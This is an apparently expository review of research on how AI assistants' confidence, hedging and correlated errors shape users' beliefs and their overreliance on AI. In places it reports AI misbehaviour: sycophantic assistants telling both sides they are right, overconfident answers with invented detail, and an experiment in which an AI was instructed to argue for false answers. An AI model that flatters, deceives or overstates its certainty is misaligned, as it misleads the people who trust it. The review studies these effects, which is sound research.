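Bara had one small language model estimate the revenue of invented companies, which averaged 500, from short memos. When the model read the same memo repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of 0.72. Based on the variances Bara estimated, the typical error would fall from 87 with one reading to 79 with an unlimited number. A method that treated 32 readings of one memo as independent produced 95% ranges that contained the true revenue only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single reading. When 16 readings came from 16 different memos, the method's ranges contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

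The same limit applies to a user who asks one assistant repeatedly or tries several apps that run on the same model. It also applies in part to assistants from different companies whenever their searches lead to the same web page.

### Same answers, same errors, same tone

Two assistants can be similar in their answers, their errors, or how confident they sound, and they can be similar in one of these ways without the others. For example, if both correctly say that the Earth orbits the Sun, they share an answer but not an error. They can also get different questions wrong yet sound equally confident because neither hedges.

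The best-known study of similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced some identical phrases.

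These percentages overstate the similarity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the earlier study's threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains. In a new test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the metaphors for time involved a river. Neither study collected answers from people, and many people might also have chosen a river.

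Evidence of shared errors is stronger, because exam questions have an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so not all of the excess agreement is peculiar to AI.

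Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As assistants improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second assistant becomes less likely to expose the ones that remain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect in a test of 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

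Similar answers to open-ended requests are a poor guide to shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on open-ended requests and on ten sets of test questions. After accounting for how similarly the models constructed their text, it found that models whose open-ended responses differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers.

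Tone matters most for the claim about public certainty, and it is the least studied of the three. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that every model stated more confidence than its accuracy justified, which suggests a common lean. But Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found large differences when asking six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and sexes. Claude Fable 5 was far underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% average stated confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was far overconfident, with 23% accuracy and 88% confidence. The test used only three short texts on one topic, so it shows that current models can err in opposite directions but not how often they do.

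Both of those studies asked for numbers, which few users request. On wording, *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that "perhaps" goes with lower confidence in several models, so they share at least some hedges. Yet *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier can tell with high accuracy which model wrote a passage, so their styles are far from identical. There is no comparison of how the leading assistants word their answers to the same contested questions, scored against the strength of the evidence. The claim's second condition, that departures are alike across products, therefore rests mainly on forecasts and exam questions.

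### Why the models resemble one another

The most obvious possible explanation for the similarity is the training text. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so if most web pages say without qualification that magnesium helps people sleep, every model learns from that certainty. Spiro found some support for a common origin in human writing, since the models' lean by topic resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. The comparison covered only five topics, so the match is weak evidence.

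Preference training could have a similar effect. Companies hire different raters, but if raters everywhere prefer plain statements, separate companies will arrive at a similar confident style. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined favored such statements. Models may also learn from one another's output, either because a developer trains on text another model generated or because people post assistants' answers online. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible source of the phrases that different models share. Learning this way would transmit tone especially directly, since the copied text includes the hedges or the lack of them.

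Outsiders can't easily separate these causes, because companies keep their training data private. But the available comparisons show that models with a common starting point tend to make more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two models trained from the same base correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Kim and colleagues likewise found more similar errors between models from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), however, a Google model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, so an assistant from a different company won't necessarily give a different opinion.

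### What pulls the assistants apart

Switching assistants still helps somewhat. In a test of twelve models on programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model. But the gain from majority voting was less than half what it would have been if the failures had been independent. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined the forecasts of 15 models using weights learned from earlier questions, and the combination beat every individual model. Identical models could not have produced that result, but ordinary users have no such weights.

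People may offer a more independent check on an AI assistant than another assistant would. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that the errors of ten AI forecasters correlated at only 0.19 to 0.41 with the errors of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is worse calibrated than their internal probabilities in African languages, but about as well calibrated in English. The same assistant's stated confidence can therefore also depart from the evidence differently depending on the user's language.

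A prompt can change the range of opinions a model gives. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 questions that invite value judgments to seven models. Assigning the model an occupation in one sentence, such as elementary school teacher, widened the range of opinions in every model. Asking for diverse perspectives, or increasing the randomness of the model's word choice, did very little. If assistants adapt in a similar way to what they know about a user, two people could get quite different answers to the same question. But Yao removed hedging language before comparing the opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' certainty also varied.

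Sycophancy could lead an assistant to give opposite answers in the same confident tone, for example by telling both sides of a dispute that they are clearly right.

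## How a reader takes on an assistant's confidence

Even if all assistants lean the same way in how confident they sound, they can change public belief only as far as readers adopt that confidence. Suppose a reader who sleeps badly thinks there is a 40% chance that magnesium would help, and an assistant tells her this is "possible". She has to decide what probability the word conveys, weigh that against her own view, and settle on a new estimate, which she may hold more or less firmly than the old one.

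People who receive advice typically move about a third of the way toward the adviser's opinion, according to research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), so w in the weighted-average model is roughly one third. The same word can then move two readers who start from the same estimate in opposite directions. A reader who takes "possible" to mean 17% lowers her estimate to about 32%, while one who takes it to mean 89% raises hers to about 56%.

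### Reading a phrase as a probability

Both readings of "possible" are plausible. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood the word to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

People also take a phrase such as "possible" to mean a higher probability when the event is more common or its consequences are worse. "Possible" deafness sounds more likely than "possible" insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. A plausible reason is that speakers soften bad news, so listeners learn to correct for tact. A reader who makes the same correction for an assistant will overestimate the risk if the assistant did not soften its wording.

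Misreadings of this kind partly cancel out across a population when they vary from person to person. They don't cancel out when nearly everyone makes the same one, such as taking "possible" to mean a higher probability when the illness is serious, even if the assistant uses the word consistently.

A percentage leaves less room for interpretation than words do, and Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer numbers when they receive information and words when they give it. But speakers often round to multiples of five, some readers have trouble with probabilities, and "65%" can suggest more precision than an assistant has.

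The weight readers give a hedge also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Below each question was only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", so participants had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

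Participants relied on answers with emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on answers with hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in everyday Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness and discount the doubt. This reliance undoes much of the benefit of a cautious style. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence in Japanese, 59% of the phrases it used were weak, but the same bilingual readers discounted the doubt in those phrases more than in the equivalent English ones.

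The study also shows that people agree only loosely on how strong a phrase is. Three raters per language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. The researchers chose raters whose earlier judgments had matched their own, so ordinary readers probably agree less.

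Readers relied even more on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is…", than on answers with emphatic ones. That fits the human ratings that Zhou and colleagues examined, which favored plain answers. Readers may place the most trust in statements with no confidence words, which is how assistants phrase their answers by default.

### Judging whether the answer is right

Readers of a full answer can also consider its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can judge an answer's reliability from its explanation. Across two experiments, 301 Americans read answers to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and participants estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these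 estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see.

When participants read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of the overestimate may have arisen because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. A participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too optimistic whatever the explanations said.

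The second experiment avoids this problem because it varied the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues wrote prompts for nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths, and put the confidence phrase at the start. People's estimates were higher when the phrase was more confident. They were also higher when the explanation was longer, even when the extra words did not improve accuracy. A long answer can therefore sound more confident than a short one with the same hedge, so counting hedges will miss some of the confidence an answer conveys.

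*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also measured what people did with the answer. In September 2023, 404 Americans each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw AI answers based on what Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave at the time. The researchers chose questions so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

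| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |

People in the group with no AI gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time without seeing it, which shows how often people would have agreed with it anyway. Unhedged AI answers raised agreement by 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 10. First-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. This comparison between groups suggests that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", but a comparison of individual answers suggests the opposite. A hedge cut agreement from 85% to 71% within the impersonal group, but only from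 80% to 73% within the first-person group, which could have been chance.

A likely explanation is that first-person hedges made people warier of the AI in general, including its unhedged answers. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" may therefore lower trust in its good answers as well as its bad ones. The study tested answers from 2023 with an artificially high error rate, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

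### Changing a belief the reader already holds

Most people in those experiments had no prior opinion about the answers, but many readers have one on a contested question. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these experiments to that situation, because it measured beliefs before and after participants read an AI's answer. The 304 American participants each used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their belief in 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, taken from controversial posts on the online forum Reddit. The AI was always right about the factual claims, and it took the participant's side on opinions half the time.

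The answers varied in detail and in tone. Short answers gave one fact and one source, while detailed ones gave at least two of each, along with statistics. "Low confidence" answers contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", and "high confidence" answers contained phrases such as "undoubtedly". "Medium confidence" answers contained neither, so they were plain statements in the ordinary tone of an assistant.

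| Tone of the answer | Average movement toward the AI's side, in points | Self-rated influence of the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 57 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 63 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 62 |

Plain and detailed answers changed beliefs the most. A participant's odds of changing sides were about 2.1 times as high after a plain answer as after a hedged one, and about 2.4 times as high after a detailed answer as after a short one. Emphatic answers moved the slider more than hedged ones but did not reliably make people change sides. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence puts people off. Their analysis compared each tone only with the hedged one, so it does not establish that plain answers are more persuasive than emphatic ones. The study of bilingual readers found the same ranking, which makes that more likely.

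Participants also moved away from the AI's position more often when its answer was hedged (23% of trials) than when it was plain (18%). Some had misread which side the AI was on, which happened in about 10% of all trials. Others may have taken the hedge as a reason to reject the answer, when it was only a reason to believe it less strongly. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, so these participants moved away from the truth. The AI's answers raised the share of participants on the correct side of those claims from 63% to 80%.

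These results give a rough estimate of w for tone alone. Changing an answer from hedged to plain moved belief by a further 5 points. If readers take a plain statement to express about 95% confidence and a hedged one about 50%, w is 5/45, or about 0.11. Using this value instead of the 0.3 in the earlier example would reduce the calculated shift in public opinion from 2.5 points to about 0.9. The estimate depends on those assumed confidence levels and on participants who mostly had degrees, said they trusted AI, and saw only one answer per question. Repeated answers on the same topic could have a larger total effect.

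People changed their views less when their initial belief was strong, and less on opinions (10.9 points) than on facts (15.4). Tone also had more effect on people who began with a weak belief. So an assistant's wording probably has little effect on committed partisans and more on people who have hardly thought about the question.

### Becoming surer of oneself

A reader could keep her answer and still become more certain of it, or of her judgment in general. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take on an AI's confidence in this way. Its 270 participants predicted people's incomes, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. They made 40 predictions at each stage and rated their own confidence throughout. For some participants the AI gave advice, for others it worked as an equal partner, and for the rest it made the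 decisions under their supervision. Half of all participants learned right away whether each decision was correct.

While the AI was present, people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI's stated confidence, and the shift persisted when the AI was no longer present. Earlier experiments found the same pattern in people working in pairs. Psychologists attribute it to imitation, which need not be deliberate.

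Copying an AI's confidence does not make a person more accurate. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time and 65% sure on average. If they work with an AI that is 85% sure and their confidence moves halfway toward the AI's, they become 75% sure but are still right 65% of the time. They are now overconfident by 10 percentage points on questions the AI never addressed. An AI that is too hesitant would make the same person underconfident. Either way, the public's certainty could change without people changing sides.

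In the study by Li and colleagues, immediate feedback on decisions weakened the effect, but users of everyday assistants seldom find out whether an answer was right. The study's AI explicitly displayed its confidence for every prediction, which assistants rarely do, and this limits how far the result applies to them. The study also tested persistence only in the last stage of a single experiment, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts for days or months.

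### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

On many questions, a reader's most accurate position is to have no opinion. Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people keep that position once an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that seldom appear in online text so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

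In the first experiment, half the participants could ask the live model each question. The tool failed on about 10% of requests, so the second experiment replaced it with recorded answers. In the next two, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, like the summaries above search results. Blank replies and "I don't know" counted as declining, while a tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

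| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 812 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 843 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
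| 4 | 853 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in "I don't know" answers is not alarming by itself, because when wrong answers carry no penalty, a person with no idea loses nothing by copying a suggestion. The confidence ratings, which only experiment 2 collected, are more concerning. Without AI and without money at stake, participants were 30% confident on average and 28% correct, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, they were 76% confident and 10% correct.

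Putting money at stake helped only a little. Participants consulted the AI less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and gave more correct answers, but they still hardly ever declined to answer. Based on the average rates in that experiment, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without it. In all three experiments that tested it, money had a similar, small effect on declining with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the effect would be weaker with AI.

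Some people must also have accepted the AI's wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own. In the groups with no money at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got about a third as many right.

The study's main limit is its choice of questions and model. In July 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions. All three failed on the car a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right about the rest. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how current assistants affect accuracy in general. It is also untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right and relying on it would often be sensible.

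These experiments also compared AI with no AI and did not vary the AI's tone. The recorded answers were almost all unhedged, and many included invented detail. One named a Fiat 500, gave its model year, and described the car as part of the character's resourceful nature. People may have responded to the confident wording, to the detail, or to having any answer at all. A group that saw the same wrong answers with "I'm not sure" in front would help separate these explanations, as would a group that got the answers from a stranger.

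### Whether facts matter more than tone

Research on conspiracy beliefs suggests that people are persuaded mostly by evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had 2,193 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their earlier work had found that such conversations had large and lasting effects. This time they removed one feature at a time to see which ones mattered.

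In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief from about 80 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The other versions compare as follows.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
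| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. Without it, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant lowered belief by 11.8 points, nearly as much as a full conversation (14.6). An unrelated chat lowered it by 1.4.

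Costello and colleagues did not vary hedging or stated confidence, so their study does not directly test facts against tone. The version without evidence comes closest, since it shows the effect of a flat contradiction without support. That effect was only about a third of the standard one, and some of it may have come from the stories. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so it could easily have missed a 5-point effect of tone, the size found by Wu and colleagues.

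The contrast with the film questions probably comes from what readers already believed. People who thought a conspiracy theory was about 80% likely had their own reasons to test the AI's arguments against, while people who had never noticed the color of an animated turtle had none. In the model, w was low when an unsupported assertion contradicted a firm belief and very high when readers had no firm belief. If the AI's plain statements about the films conveyed 95% confidence, a rise from 30 to 76 implies a w of about 0.7, although that figure includes the effect of receiving an answer as well as the effect of its tone.

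Longer explanations made readers more confident in exam and trivia answers they could not judge, but halving the length of the AI's messages did not detectably weaken its case against conspiracy theories. The shorter messages kept most of their factual content and mainly dropped the friendly and rhetorical parts. Content seems to matter more when readers can follow an argument, and they fall back on length, fluency and tone when they can't.

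Most contested questions lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on the reader. A nutritionist and an insomniac who ask about magnesium read the same sentence, but only the nutritionist can tell whether it overstates what the trials found. Tone is therefore likely to have its largest effect on questions that researchers dispute but that are new to the reader.

Like tone, the choice of facts conveys confidence, as it did in the research summaries that left out a study's limits.

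### Wordings that help readers tell good answers from bad

A hedge helps when it appears on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the confidence phrase in an explanation matched the model's internal probability, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, so their data show the effect of a hedge on right and wrong answers separately. This gives a sense of the harm that badly placed hedges do.

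| Type of hedge | Participants correct when the AI was right: unhedged → hedged | Participants correct when the AI was wrong: unhedged → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% → 89% | 44% → 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% → 83% | 33% → 48% |

An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by 15 points when the AI's answer was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the answer was right. A first-person hedge raised it by 8 and lowered it by 3. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, even random hedging raised accuracy slightly on average. If the same effects held for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, random impersonal hedges would lower readers' accuracy on the hedged answers by about 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 15, or 9 points, and random first-person hedges would lower it by about 2. As assistants become more accurate, then, a blanket "I'm not sure" does more harm, and it matters more that they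 hedge the answers likely to be wrong.

Many readers trust an AI's wrong answer too much even when it is hedged. When the AI was wrong and hedged, about half of participants were correct, compared with 65% of those who had no AI. Hedging did lead some participants to check, and in the first-person group, the share who reported searching the internet rose from 23% for unhedged answers to 34% for hedged ones.

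Explaining the reason for doubt, as the best answers in the NPR test did, may work better than a hedge alone. Readers can check a reason, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that people respond to specific reasons. But none of these experiments compared a hedge alone with a stated reason, so the advantage is plausible but unproven.

Where an answer expresses doubt probably matters too. Both experiments that improved readers' judgment put the doubt at the very start of the answer, and neither tested a late caveat like the one in Meta AI's sixth paragraph.

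Emphatic words such as "undoubtedly" are of little use, because a plain statement persuades at least as well when the answer is right. This also makes a plain statement the riskiest wording when the answer is wrong. Developers who want readers to doubt a weak claim have to add an expression of uncertainty that suits the language, since a phrase that makes an English reader pause may seem merely polite to a Japanese reader.

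## Why readers seldom check, and when that is reasonable

Even when a medical answer began with "I'm not sure", only about a third of participants reported searching the internet. Skipping the check can be sensible. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always catches a mistake. A reader who checks every answer spends 200 minutes for each mistake she finds if the assistant is right 95% of the time, but 25 minutes if it is right 60% of the time. To decide whether to check, she needs to know how likely the answer is to be right, and often she can judge that only by the assistant's confidence.

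### Relying on people who know more

Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when someone believes something on another person's word without being able to check the grounds. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is often rational and that nobody can avoid it. Suppose a cardiologist has good reasons to believe that a drug is safe, but her patient cannot follow the trial data. Her training and other doctors' recommendations can still give the patient good reasons to believe that she has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make the patient's belief in the drug's safety rational.

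No one has the time or talent to do all the research behind their beliefs, so someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable ones. Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. Getting a second opinion also requires trusting an expert, since a patient who asks another doctor about the first must rely on what that doctor says.

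More controversially, Hardwig holds that the patient has evidence only about the cardiologist, not about the drug itself. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects that claim but agrees that experts depend on one another. Either way, the patient's belief is only as good as the cardiologist's reasons and her honesty in reporting them.

Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, lies, or gives in to pressure from colleagues. When experts disagree, he says, the layperson should suspend judgment or admit that any opinion has no rational basis. But a reader can follow this advice only if she knows that they disagree. If she asks an AI assistant whether magnesium helps people sleep and gets a plain "yes", the answer gives her no reason to suspend judgment.

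An assistant has not done the research, so it is also not an expert in Hardwig's sense. It is more like an acquaintance who reports what the cardiologists think. Relying on such a report is reasonable if it conveys their doubts as well as their conclusions.

People can also mistake others' knowledge for their own. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) reports four experiments in which participants read descriptions of unfamiliar natural phenomena, without explanations. Participants rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon than when told that scientists did not. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan predicted and found the same effect in China (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*).

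An assistant can offer an explanation of almost anything, so it could give people this feeling of understanding about many more subjects. That is an extrapolation, since the experiments involved scientists and not assistants. But it suggests that people may also skip checking because they feel they already understand something, which is a much less sensible reason than saving time.

### What a confident speaker risks

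Paying attention to confidence usually works well between people. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that people are confident when they know they are right, and that this confidence makes them persuasive. Pairs of participants conferred and then had to identify a target, but only one member of each pair had strong information about it. An experiment with faces supported the idea. In this situation, a listener who follows the more confident partner tends to follow the better-informed one.

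Anyone can sound confident, so listeners need some protection against bluffing. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues propose that confident speakers stake their reputation on what they claim. In their experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice proved wrong, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. The confident adviser also lost more trust than an adviser whom participants had followed for being competent. If speakers expect this penalty, they have a reason to sound sure only when they are.

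The penalty for overconfidence depends on how the speaker expressed it. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through manner, such as posture or tone of voice. Both made a better first impression than cautious people did. After participants learned that the confident people had performed poorly, they rated those who had stated their confidence below the cautious ones. Those who had only shown it stayed ahead, unless their manner clearly referred to a specific claim that participants could see was false. Without such a link, the speaker could plausibly deny having been sure.

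An assistant's plain statement may offer similar deniability. "Magnesium improves sleep" sounds certain but gives no confidence level that a reader could later check against the facts, and a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes adds another excuse. Tenney and colleagues studied how people judge other people, so this parallel is untested.

### Why an assistant faces less of this discipline

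A reader can penalize misplaced confidence only after discovering it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* why this seldom happens. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so errors are hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late and have many causes. An insomniac who takes magnesium and then sleeps better can't tell whether the magnesium helped. Some political and historical questions never have a decisive result.

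Other people rarely check an assistant's answers for the user, because those answers are usually private. Other doctors are likely to object when a doctor overstates a finding on television, but they don't see an assistant overstate the same finding to one user.

Noticing an error may barely lower a user's trust in the assistant. If a user has seen 95 of 100 answers turn out right and the next one turns out wrong, they have reason to lower their estimate of its accuracy only from 95% to 94% (95 out of 101). That is a sound response to a single error, even if the 100 answers were about recipes and capital cities and are weak evidence of how accurate the assistant is on disputed medical questions.

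Companies still face some pressure to make their assistants accurate. They compete for users, auditors publish their failures, and obvious falsehoods bring bad press and lawsuits, though a missing "probably" is unlikely to bring either.

### Assistants that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested how well users can judge an assistant's reliability. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI and answered those again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for on each question and allowed it to say false things.

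In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the AI argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four discussions. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the last question, which the participant had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants got a one-line hint instead of each discussion. Across all versions, confidence moved an average of 29 points toward the wrong answer, on a scale where moving from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other is 100 points.

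| Feedback after each discussion | AI's record in the first four | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Movement toward it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 61 |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 24 |
| No | Always right | 38% | 35 |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 42 |

The AI's record made a large difference when users got feedback. Without feedback, the 10-point gap in favor of the always-wrong AI could have been due to chance. The top row is closest to everyday use in one respect, because current assistants are usually right. A good record that users could verify made the AI's eventual mistake more persuasive.

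Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet on the last question they switched to its answer about as often (89% and 90%). Readers with little prior knowledge are the least able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Among people who were 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point.

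These results probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary assistants, which aren't designed to defend false answers. The participants had no financial reason to be accurate, and the five discussions took place in one session. Jones and colleagues measured belief immediately afterward and did not vary the AI's tone. The strongest finding is the contrast between the groups with and without feedback, because the same AI argued the same way in both.

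Feedback does not always change minds. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed 7,200 trials in which 240 people learned right away whether an AI had been correct, then used a slider to estimate its future accuracy. In 67% of trials, the estimate did not change. Some people may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider.

### Accepting wrong answers to puzzles

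Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others.

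In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

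In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave did not test money and feedback separately. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, money alone had little effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know", so feedback may explain most of the increase in rejected answers.

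"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behavior. Shaw and Nave apply the term whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, even if that person thought about the answer and found it convincing, or would have made the same mistake alone.

The figures also support using the chatbot. If it is right on a share a of the puzzles, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is 71a + 31.5(1 − a) percent. This exceeds the 45.8% they achieved alone whenever a is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles. Even the experimental chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, raised average accuracy to about 51%. But confidence rose by 12 points and accuracy by only 5, so people also became more overconfident.

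### When dependence improves beliefs

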